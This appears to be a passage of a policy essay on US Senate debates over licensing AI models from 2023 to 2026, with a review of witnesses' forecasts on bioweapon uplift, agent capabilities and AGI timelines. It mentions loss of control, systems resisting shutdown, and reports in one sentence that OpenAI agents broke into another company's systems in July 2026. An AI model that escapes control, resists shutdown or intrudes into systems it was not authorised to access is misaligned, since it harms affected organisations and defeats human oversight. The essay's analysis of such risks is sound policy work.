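Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, asked how the witnesses would protect consumers. He listed statutes, lawsuits and agencies as the three established ways. He pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and asked whether AI tools should need a license too. Altman said yes. Graham then asked about an agency "more nimble and smarter than Congress, which should be easy to create". Altman said OpenAI would be enthusiastic, and Marcus said "Absolutely."

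IBM's Christina Montgomery did not think the country needed a new agency. When Graham asked whether companies should need a license to produce these tools, she said "some of them, potentially, yes". Graham seemed baffled that anyone could call a technology transformative and still see no need for an agency to deal with it.

Montgomery defended what IBM called precision regulation, which meant regulating particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Congress would define the riskiest uses and apply the strictest rules to them. Companies would have to tell people when they were interacting with an AI system and, for high-risk uses, assess the likely effects and test for bias. Existing regulators could enforce much of this in the industries they already knew. She worried that waiting for a new agency would delay action on current harms.

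Her argument about delay is good, but the existing regulators weren't ready either. Chris Coons of Delaware said they lacked money and many of the legal powers they would need, and Montgomery agreed. Congress would have to pass a law whichever design it chose.

Hirono raised a more basic objection to regulating uses. A person can ask the same chatbot for a joke or for help with election fraud, and the company that built it can't know in advance what each customer will ask for. Use-based rules work best on a business that a regulator can find, such as a bank that uses AI to decide who gets a loan. They are much less effective against a terrorist, who is already breaking the law, and have no effect on a system that escapes human control, because by then nobody is using it. Montgomery's approach therefore suited the harms that most concerned her, but Altman's was a better fit for those that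 most concerned the safety researchers.

Montgomery later conceded to Cory Booker that an AI agency might be useful, but she did not change her mind about what it should regulate. Booker noted that several federal agencies regulate cars, each covering a different problem, and asked whether she could imagine a need for a nimble AI agency as well. "Oh, absolutely," she said. When he asked her to encourage Congress to design one, she replied that Congress should have the skills and resources to regulate "the uses of the technology".

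### Three reforms in plain English

Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three specific reforms they would make "if you were queen or king for a day". Montgomery began with transparency and governance. Kennedy cut in to ask what she meant by transparency, who would do the governing and under which rules. She eventually proposed defining the highest-risk uses, requiring impact assessments, disclosing what data went into a model and how well it performs, and protecting the data.

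Marcus made three more concrete proposals. The first was a safety review before a company offered a product to something like 100 million people, similar to the Food and Drug Administration's review of new medicines. Kennedy called this a good proposal, although he wasn't sure he agreed with it. Marcus also wanted an agency that would monitor products after release and could recall them, and more money for research on trustworthy AI.

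Altman's three reforms fitted together as a single system:

1. A new agency would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, and could take the license away.
2. It would apply safety standards based on tests for dangerous abilities, which a model would have to pass before deployment.
3. Independent experts, working for neither the company nor the agency, would check whether the model had passed.

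This was the most complete design anyone offered that day. It left open how safe was safe enough, which would be the hardest thing for the agency to decide. Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to run the agency. "I love my current job," Altman said, and he offered to send the names of people who could run it. The offer was presumably innocent, but it shows how an industry can supply its own regulators.

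Marcus wanted to go further than a licensing office. He told Dick Durbin that AI probably needed a Cabinet-level organization because the risks were many and the field was changing quickly. He also favored an international agency, partly for the companies' sake. Training a large model is expensive, and he thought it would be absurd to train a separate one to meet the rules of each of 190 countries.

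### The case for asking permission first

A license can stop harm before it happens. At the July hearing, Dario Amodei used this argument to support tests that could keep a model off the market. With threats to public safety and national security, he said, "we never want the bad things to happen in the first place". A license also gives the government continuing power over a company. Graham thought developers would take more care if the government could put them out of business, and Altman agreed that an agency should have that power.

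Requiring permission also shifts the work of proving safety from the regulator to the company. Under an ordinary ban on dangerous products, a regulator has to discover the danger and prove it, usually with fewer staff and less information than the company. Marcus wanted the developer to make a "safety case", a documented argument that a product's benefits outweigh its harms, and he wanted outside scientists to review it. His example was Auto-GPT, a program that lets a chatbot take actions on the internet. Under his plan, its makers would have had to show that they had dealt with the cybersecurity risks before they could release it.

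A license, though, is only as reliable as the test a system must pass to get it. Stuart Russell told the July hearing that nuclear designers originally had to show that a reactor would suffer a major core accident no more than once in 10,000 years. The standard later rose to one million years, and then to ten million. Regulators could demand this because engineers understood the materials and could calculate how backup systems would fail. Russell said the equivalent understanding of AI was in its infancy. In 2023, nobody could have calculated that a model would go rogue no more than once in 10,000 years, or checked such a calculation.

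This weakens the case for licensing without defeating it. A regulator that couldn't measure a model's danger could still require the developer to guard it against theft, report accidents and stop when told to. These duties are worth having even if the safety test is poor. The worst result would be if the public treated a license as proof of safety, when it proved only that a company had passed that year's tests.

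### Capture, small companies and foreign rivals

Blumenthal supported an agency but warned the May witnesses that it would need money and scientific expertise. Congress could create ten new agencies, he said, but without those resources "you guys will run circles around them". He added that for every success in government regulation, you can think of five failures.

Russell later gave the federal Do Not Call list as an example of a rule without enforcement. As he understood it, the list makes it a crime for companies to make robocalls to people who have signed up. He guessed that callers commit hundreds of billions of these crimes a year, or possibly a trillion.

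Peter Welch of Vermont, who had already proposed a commission to regulate digital platforms, asked the witnesses in May what could go wrong with an agency. Altman said it might slow American companies until China overtook them, or impose costs that a firm like OpenAI could bear but small companies could not. Marcus added regulatory capture, in which the government appears to act while the rules mainly keep out "the little players". Both men supported licensing, and investors later raised the same objections against it.

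Requiring licenses only for models that are very expensive to train would address much of the complaint about small companies, because startups and university laboratories would be exempt. Altman wanted the pressure to fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, but he also warned that a smaller model can cause great harm. As training gets cheaper, the government must either lower the threshold and burden more small developers, or keep it where it is and let a growing number of dangerous models go unlicensed.

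Licensing also suits an industry with very few companies. Booker told Altman he found the concentration of corporate power terrifying. Altman saw dangers too, but said there was some benefit in having fewer companies "to keep a careful eye on". An agency can indeed inspect three laboratories more thoroughly than three hundred, but this is less reassuring to someone who, like Hawley, mainly fears a company that nobody can challenge.

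An American agency would also have no direct power over a foreign laboratory. Durbin raised this in May, and Altman replied that the United States could influence other countries because so few companies make competitive AI chips. But William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, told senators in September that "no nation, and certainly no company, controls a chokepoint". Nvidia had an interest in discouraging limits on chip sales, and its importance to the industry makes Dally's claim harder to believe. Still, a foreign developer with enough chips could ignore an American licensing requirement unless its government cooperated.

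### Hawley's alternative

Hawley distrusted agencies because, he said, for 100 years the industries they were supposed to oversee had usually ended up controlling them. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked. He proposed that Congress give anyone harmed by generative AI the right to sue in federal court, including through class actions. This would crowdsource enforcement, with victims finding violations that a regulator had missed or ignored.

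Altman asked whether people couldn't already sue OpenAI. Hawley replied that no federal law guaranteed it. Marcus said that the plan would make a lot of lawyers wealthy and that a lawsuit can take a decade. Hawley asked if he really thought lawsuits were slower than Congress, and Marcus said that in some ways he did. Hawley's better reply was that companies respond to the threat of a lawsuit long before a verdict, and he asked how IBM would like to be sued for $100 billion.

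Montgomery pointed out that using AI does not remove liability under existing law. A lender that discriminates is responsible whether a person or a program made the decision. Lawsuits work fairly well in such cases, because there is a victim, a defendant with money and a harm that a court can recognize. Marcus gave a harder case, in which a foreign government spreads billions of pieces of false information and no single one does enough damage to sue over.

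Hawley offered lawsuits as a substitute for an agency, but the two can support each other, as Blumenthal argued in July. By then, he and Hawley had introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act to keep AI companies from using Section 230 as a defense against lawsuits. The bill, which Hawley called the first bipartisan Senate bill to put safeguards around AI development, did not include a licensing requirement.

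The main designs differed in when they would take effect and which harms they would miss:

| Design | Supporters in 2023 | When it takes effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| License for powerful models | Altman, Marcus, Bengio, Russell | Before release, and possibly before training | Depends on tests that scientists are still inventing |
| Compulsory tests, run by any capable agency | Amodei | During training and before release | The same |
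| Rules for high-risk uses | Montgomery, Ng | When a business puts AI to use | Does little about criminals or loss of control |
| Lawsuits | Hawley | After harm, though the threat works sooner | Slow, and useless after a catastrophe |

### Common ground in July

At the July 25 hearing, Blumenthal listed the standards on which he thought Congress was building a bipartisan consensus. The first was "establishing a licensing regime for companies that are engaged in high-risk AI development", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The others included independent testing, limits on AI in elections and nuclear warfare, and labels for AI-generated content. He overstated the consensus, since none of the other senators there asked a question about licensing.

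The two academic witnesses supported licensing. Yoshua Bengio asked for licenses that would cover people as well as organizations, so a researcher might need one personally, as a pilot does. Stuart Russell argued that if AI developed as expected, it would produce most of the country's economic output, and that it made no sense for such a technology to have no overall regulator.

Amodei wanted models to pass tests before release but was "very agnostic" about whether a new agency or an existing one ran them. He cared more about speed. If a company can't release a model until the government is satisfied with its tests, and the government can recall the model later, the company effectively needs a license. Amodei's proposal therefore differed from the others mainly in that it could start inside an existing agency, which already had offices and staff.

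### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Blumenthal called the September 8 framework "the first tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint" for AI protections and hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*.

The text, published by Senator Blumenthal's office, is an outline in five parts, and the license comes first. Its example of a general-purpose model that would need one was GPT-4, and its example of a high-risk use was facial recognition. Besides registering with the oversight body, companies would have to maintain four things:

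- a program for managing risks;
- testing before deployment;
- controls on the data they use;
- a system for reporting harmful incidents.

The body could audit companies seeking licenses, would publish a database of models and incidents, and would monitor AI's effects on the economy, including jobs. The senators also tried to answer the objections from May. Strict conflict-of-interest rules would limit the movement of staff between the body and the industry, making capture less likely. State attorneys general might share the power to enforce the law, and victims could sue, so the public wouldn't have to depend on a single federal office. Hawley now accepted an agency, and the outline included the right to sue that he had asked for.

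The senators left out some of the most important details. They did not explain when the body could refuse or withdraw a license, though these powers are what distinguish licensing from registration. They set no threshold of computing power or ability, and they did not address open-source models, whose developers can't recall copies or report what users do with them. CSET, the Georgetown center whose director had raised the possibility of licensing AI software in testimony to the House in June, noted that Congress would need to define key elements before anyone could license AI companies properly.

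The senators also went further than Altman had in May, because they named GPT-4 and so would have required a license for a model his company was already selling. Altman had wanted to license powerful future systems.

The outline also doesn't mention extinction or loss of control. It deals with privacy, civil rights, deepfakes, children and foreign adversaries. It uses "safety brakes", Microsoft's name for a shutdown mechanism, for a much milder requirement that companies tell people when AI is making a decision about them and let them ask for a human review. That is a sensible protection for someone refused a loan, but it wouldn't stop a system that resists being switched off. A licensing body could still have addressed catastrophic risk, since testing and risk management were conditions of the license, but the outline didn't require it to.

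Safety groups were delighted with the framework anyway. Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* "wholeheartedly" endorsed licenses for models like GPT-4, along with the provisions on liability and on controlling the spread of advanced AI. Daniel Colson, who ran another AI policy institute, called licensing for training and deployment one of safety advocates' three most important aims, according to The Fashion Law's *As Governments Focus on AI, U.S. Senators Introduce Bipartisan Framework*. Safety groups probably saw, as opponents of licensing also could, that a licensing body could tighten its own rules once it existed.

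### The September 12 hearing

Four days after the announcement, Blumenthal and Hawley invited three witnesses to discuss it. "And make no mistake, there will be regulation," Blumenthal told them, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. "The only question is, how soon and what?"

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave licensing the strongest support it received from a large company that year. In written testimony quoted in Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023), he called the framework "a strong and positive step". He told the subcommittee that a license was "indispensable in certain high-risk scenarios" and compared it to a driver's license. But he thought it would be a mistake to rely on one agency for everything, and that the Food and Drug Administration, for example, should keep approving medicines and would have to learn how to assess the AI in them.

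Smith's version combines Altman's design with Montgomery's and is more persuasive than either alone. A central body would deal with the most powerful models, whose uses nobody can list in advance, and the specialist agencies would deal with AI in the products they already regulate. The disadvantage is that the government would need AI experts in a dozen places at once, and Blumenthal had already doubted that it could find enough for one.

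Dally put more trust in existing law. He told senators that industry rules already covered many uses of AI. He could accept stricter licensing for AI services in high-risk sectors, but he dismissed the main reason for licensing models based on their power alone, saying that "uncontrollable artificial general intelligence is science fiction". He argued that an AI program takes an input and produces an output, and that it can't do harm if a person stands between the output and anything dangerous.

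Blumenthal replied that science fiction has a way of coming true. Dally's safeguard also depends on every developer and customer choosing to keep a person in charge. Auto-GPT already let a chatbot act on the internet, and companies had good commercial reasons to remove the person, because people are slow and expensive. If keeping a person in charge makes AI safe, that is a reason to require it by law.

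Blumenthal also responded to people who thought existing laws were enough. He said that the country has laws against unfair competition and on airline safety, but that nobody argues these make special rules for medical devices unnecessary.

The third witness, Woodrow Hartzog of Boston University's law school, worried that the senators would do too little. He called audits, assessments and certifications "half measures" that were necessary but easy for companies to turn into box-checking, and said they would do nothing to change the profits that encourage harmful products. He wanted lawmakers to regulate how companies design AI systems, to impose duties of loyalty and care, and to ban some practices outright, including emotion recognition and predictive policing. He argued that lawmakers who go straight to guardrails never ask whether a system should exist.

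This is an awkward point for supporters of licensing, because a company that meets the conditions for a license can expect to receive one, and may later cite it when someone objects to the product. Hartzog asked whether a system should exist because he was concerned about surveillance, and Malo Bourgon asked the same question about smarter-than-human AI.

Hawley's exchange with Smith showed that licensing was still far from being law. Hawley wanted Microsoft to raise the minimum age for its Bing chatbot, which he put at 13, and asked why parents should trust the company. Smith said he wasn't asking for trust, and that this was why there was a licensing obligation. Hawley pointed out that there wasn't one, and Smith explained that he meant the obligation in the senators' own framework. Hawley asked for a commitment on the spot, but Smith didn't give him one.

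Kennedy thought Congress was "not nearly ready" to write a bill that "looks like somebody designed it on purpose", and he expected small steps. He and Brian Schatz of Hawaii had a short bill to let consumers know when they were looking at AI-generated content and who owned the program that made it. Kennedy's forecast was more accurate than Blumenthal's, since 2023 ended without a bill to create the licensing body.

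### What the show of hands meant

The day after that hearing, according to Schumer, every guest at the first AI Insight Forum raised a hand when asked whether government should play some role in regulating AI. The question was too broad to show whether the industry was ready for strict rules, though people have sometimes treated the response as a sign that it was.

All three May witnesses supported regulation, Montgomery as sincerely as Altman. They disagreed only when Graham asked about an agency and a license. Most people who advised the Senate that autumn would also have supported some regulation. Bonnie Castillo of the nurses' union and Ng both favored a role for government, but Ng opposed licensing the underlying models.

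Raising a hand in front of a Senate majority leader also didn't commit anyone to supporting a particular rule. In May, Blumenthal had said that industries often come to Congress in favor of rules, "but not those rules", though he thought the May witnesses were more sincere. Schumer would have learned more if he had repeated Graham's two questions and published the count. The show of hands is good evidence that no one in the room defended leaving AI entirely alone, but it isn't evidence of whether they supported licensing.

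### The 2024 roadmap

Licensing still had some support among the forum hosts. Todd Young of Indiana and Maria Cantwell of Washington planned a bill to license the deployment of advanced models, according to IAPP's *US senators to introduce legislation creating licensing regime for advanced AI systems*, which relied on Politico's reporting. Their plan is weak evidence of what the final bill would have contained. A bipartisan group of senators also wrote to Schumer proposing federal oversight to guard against "potential catastrophic risks".

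The four hosts published their conclusions on May 15, 2024, as *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, usually called the Senate AI roadmap. They did not propose a license or a new agency. They encouraged companies to test their systems thoroughly and to hold back any that failed to meet industry standards. They also asked Senate committees to work out when the law should require an evaluation before release.

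They were much more definite about money, and wanted federal spending on AI research outside defense to reach at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible. They named a specific sum for innovation but asked for further study of safety rules, which fits the order of priorities Schumer had announced in June 2023.

Civil-society groups replied that month with a "shadow report", *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat*. They complained that the hosts had spent months listening to the industry and then offered it public money with few enforceable rules. That describes the roadmap fairly, though the hosts had always said committees would write the laws. The groups were mainly concerned with present harms, so their disappointment should not count as support for licensing powerful models.

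### Later bills and Altman's change of position

Altman returned to the Senate on May 8, 2025, to testify before the Commerce Committee about competition with China. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the committee, asked how harmful a heavy-handed European-style system of prior approval would be. Altman said it would be disastrous. Cruz's wording invited that answer, and Altman might have replied differently to a question about a narrow license for a few extremely powerful models. But he didn't draw that distinction, and two years earlier he had answered an equally leading question from Graham with a plain yes.

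By 2025, Republicans controlled the Senate, President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and OpenAI faced stronger competition. Any of these changes might explain Altman's shift, or he may have really changed his mind about how well governments would use the power to license AI. His critics had predicted that he would back away from licensing once it looked likely to bind him, but by 2025 licensing no longer looked likely.

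Hawley and Blumenthal tried again that September with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would set up a Department of Energy program to test AI systems for dangers such as loss of control and use as a weapon. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part before releasing them or face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

The new bill addressed the safety researchers' warnings more directly than the 2023 framework did, because it named their main fear. But it gave the government less power over each release. Developers would have to hand over information and submit to tests, whereas a licensing body could have refused permission based on the results. The bill also resembles Amodei's July 2023 suggestion in using an existing department, although the senators may not have got the idea from him.

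Altman's openness in 2026 to mandatory testing put him roughly where Amodei had stood three years earlier. On November 30 of that year, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. The Next Web reported that a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The proposal revives the capability threshold that Altman described to Ossoff, but with an agreement among laboratories instead of a federal agency. As of late 2026, a developer still needs no federal license to train or release an AI model, however powerful.

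## How the witnesses' forecasts have held up

Several witnesses gave senators forecasts with dates in 2023, and a few of those dates have passed. Dario Amodei's forecasts have held up best. He expected AI to become dangerous in biology around 2025 or 2026, and in 2025 leading developers began adding safeguards because they could no longer rule out the danger. But nobody has shown that a beginner with a chatbot can make a biological weapon, and there is no public record of a mass-casualty attack that relied on a chatbot. Most of the forecasts about human-level AI are for dates still years or decades away.

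| Speaker | Claim in 2023 | Record to December 2026 | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | In two to three years, a substantial risk that AI could supply every missing step for a biological attack | Developers could not rule this out in 2025, but that year's chatbots gave novices no significant help in a laboratory trial | Borne out as a risk; failed as an ability of mid-2025 models; open for 2026 models |
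| Amodei | Congress needed restraints in place by about 2025 or 2026 to avoid "a really bad time" | No federal licensing; no known mass-casualty attack | Not yet testable |
| Amodei | AI agents were not yet effective but showed where the field was going | Agents can finish some tasks that take a person days | Borne out |
| Amodei | Truly autonomous AI would take longer than the biological danger, perhaps not much longer | Agents remain weaker at open-ended work | Not yet testable |
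| Bengio | Human-level AI in a few years to a few decades | Models still fall short of people on some tests of judgment | Not yet testable |
| Marcus | AGI perhaps 50 years away | Rapid progress since | Not yet testable, but looks too long |
| Kaplan | An impact like the industrial revolution's might begin within a decade | Seven years left | Not yet testable |
| Ng | Making a bioweapon would stay hard even with AI | The same laboratory trial, though bad advice caused some of the failures | Borne out for mid-2025 models |
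| Ng | Cheap, plentiful cures would come before AI-made plagues | Neither has come | Not yet testable |
| Ng | Roughly a 1 in 10 million chance of extinction through an AI takeover within 100 years | Three years have passed | Not yet testable |
| Casado | The industry had solved the "blackbox" problem | Researchers were still working on it | Failed |
| Casado | The United States held a "distinct edge" over China | Russell had told senators much the same | Borne out for 2023 |

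### Amodei's deadline for biology

Amodei forecast only "a substantial risk" from systems two to three years away, meaning between July 2025 and July 2026. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he also warned Hawley of "a really bad time" if restraints were not in place by "2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024". He did not predict an attack in those years, though his warning was easy to hear that way.

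The companies' safety reports roughly matched his timeline. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter tier of the scaling policy that Kaplan had described to the eighth forum. The company could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. Two months later OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice do severe biological harm. Both companies acted because they were uncertain. Such uncertainty can arise because a model has improved or because the tests are too weak to rule out the risk, and outsiders can't easily tell which mattered more.

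In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for risky biological research. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, observed that the company had blocked the chats voluntarily, with no legal safeguards to back this up. Research that could support a weapon is still some way from an attack, and trained scientists have the least need for a chatbot to fill gaps in their knowledge. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日*, published in Japanese the same month, noted that users had asked Anthropic's models how to make dangerous pathogens, and that many scientists thought existing safeguards were enough.

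### The trial with 153 novices

The best independent evidence comes from a 2025 trial run by the organization Active Site. It recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave some of them chatbots and the rest only the internet. Over eight weeks, they worked alone on laboratory tasks modeled on recovering infectious virus from genetic material. The two groups' overall success rates did not differ significantly.

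The trial used chatbots from mid-2025, two years after Amodei testified, so it is close to a direct test of the early end of his forecast window. The novices did not get what they were missing from the models, and Ng's comparison with winning an Olympic medal seemed apt.

But a reanalysis by researchers at RAND and the biosecurity organization SecureBio made the result harder to interpret. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the participants' notebooks and chatbot conversations, focusing on one task in which people had to choose the right DNA fragments and then assemble them in the laboratory. The original analysis counted 56 people in the chatbot group as having chosen correctly, but only 12 of them went on to succeed, which made a lack of hands-on skill look like the main obstacle.

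Many of the 56, however, had requested a mix of right and wrong fragments. Of the 60 people who requested materials, 27 used the wrong fragments and another four used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 (41 percent) did.

So the chatbots had often failed at the part of the task that needed no laboratory work. If better advice had led the other 31 people to choose correctly, and they had succeeded at the same rate as those who did, the group would have had about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and think future trials could find that AI helps more. The trial therefore can't settle whether Amodei was right about the later end of his window.

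In another SecureBio article, *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) dispute that laboratory inexperience offers much protection, arguing that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational skills. They and their coauthors have about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. But most of the biologists Ng consulted, who presumably had experience too, thought the work would stay hard. Repeating the trial with current models would give better evidence than either opinion.

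### Agents

In July 2023 Amodei called programs like Auto-GPT "not particularly effective" but possibly "a taste of the future". He was right on both counts.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can finish. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) defined this measure, the 50 percent time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. The model's horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of finishing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

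In March 2025, the longest time horizon of any model was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems. Russell had said that such behavior should trigger a kill switch. METR investigated the incident.

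METR's trend is more certain than the exact number of hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put METR's top figure anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

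A more basic objection is that real work is messier than any test. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data from inside AI companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times those OpenAI had found internally and 41 times those Google had found. By OpenAI's own figures, its agents in October 2026 completed, without help, an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That is far less impressive than 27 hours, but it is double the 23 percent of March, and agents that can do this are hardly ineffective in the sense Amodei meant.

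Amodei didn't say what would count as truly autonomous AI, and his three-year window ended only recently, so it would be unfair to call that forecast right or wrong.

### Dates for human-level AI

Bengio's range was so wide that only a very early arrival or a very long delay could have proved it wrong. In his December 2023 statement, he attributed the range to all three winners of the 2018 Turing Award: Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and himself. He was most worried about the early end. He had told the July hearing that a period of about five years would be "really worrisome" because people would need more time to prepare. Those five years end in July 2028.

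Marcus's "maybe let's say it's 50 years" was only a loose guess, and 2073 is a long way off, but the estimate already looks too long. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of the May hearing, he also predicted that in 20 years people would laugh at the AI of 2023 because it was unreliable and "couldn't really do planning". Agents can now sometimes finish three days' worth of programming, so the AI of 2023 already looks poor by comparison, well before the 20 years are up.

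Models' poor performance on open-ended work is the best reason to doubt that AGI has arrived or is about to. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These failures matter a lot for the dates Bengio and Marcus gave for AGI, because AGI would have to do more than work a computer can grade. Altman's distinction between tasks and jobs still applies, since much of a job is deciding which task to do next.

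But Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on hard-to-score work too. Earlier that month, METR had estimated in a heavily redacted study that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, as Newsroom America reported. If that is right, the near end of Bengio's range deserves more weight than it did in 2023.

Omaar gave no date for AGI, but METR now does some of the testing that she wanted a new institute to do. Because AGI has no agreed definition, Bengio and Marcus could disagree about whether a future system qualifies, and therefore about whose forecast was right.

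### The skeptics' other claims

Casado's claim about the "blackbox" problem was already wrong when he made it. His remark about an American edge over China was sounder, and Russell had returned from China with much the same impression. Casado's actual prediction, that overbearing rules such as licensing would give China the lead, is untested because Congress never passed such rules.

Ng's forecast that cures would come before plagues can't be judged until one of the two arrives. His signal, a flood of cheap medicines, has already proved slow as an alarm, since Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their safeguards in 2025 without waiting for it. He may also have been right that exposing software flaws favors defenders, but he didn't say how to measure who was ahead.

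### Capability and the odds of extinction

Someone can forecast capabilities well and still be wrong about extinction. LeCun shared Bengio's range of dates for AGI, yet he has publicly dismissed the idea that AI threatens human survival. People can agree about when AGI will arrive but disagree about what goals it will have and whether anyone could stop it.

Of the three steps in Ng's calculation, METR's horizons are most relevant to the third, whether a rogue system could gain the means to kill everyone. They are ambiguous on the second, because more capable AI might also be better at catching a rogue system. They provide almost no evidence on the first, whether a leading system would adopt a goal that involves wiping out humanity. Kaplan's proposed experiments on deception would test that step more directly than another doubling of task length.

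The absence of a catastrophe doesn't settle whose forecasts were right either. None of the safety researchers had told senators to expect extinction by 2026, so they also expected humanity to survive this long. Omaar made the general point in 2023, warning after her collider comparison that "the absence of catastrophe does not mean that policymakers should ignore potential risks".

Human survival is only weak evidence against a forecast that gave extinction a 10 percent chance. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina cited a researcher's estimate that the chance of human extinction by 2030 was over 10 percent, and was unsure what to make of it. If someone thinks it equally likely that the chance is exactly 10 percent or practically zero, survival past 2030 should lower their confidence in the 10 percent figure only from 50 percent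 to about 47, because survival had a 90 percent chance under that figure and a nearly 100 percent chance under the other.

Forecasts of smaller disasters are easier to learn from. Anyone who in 2023 gave even odds of a mass-casualty biological attack with AI's help by the end of 2026 should now trust their own judgment somewhat less. Amodei did not make that forecast. As models improve and spread, each further year without such an attack should be slightly stronger evidence against such forecasts, unless safeguards are preventing one.
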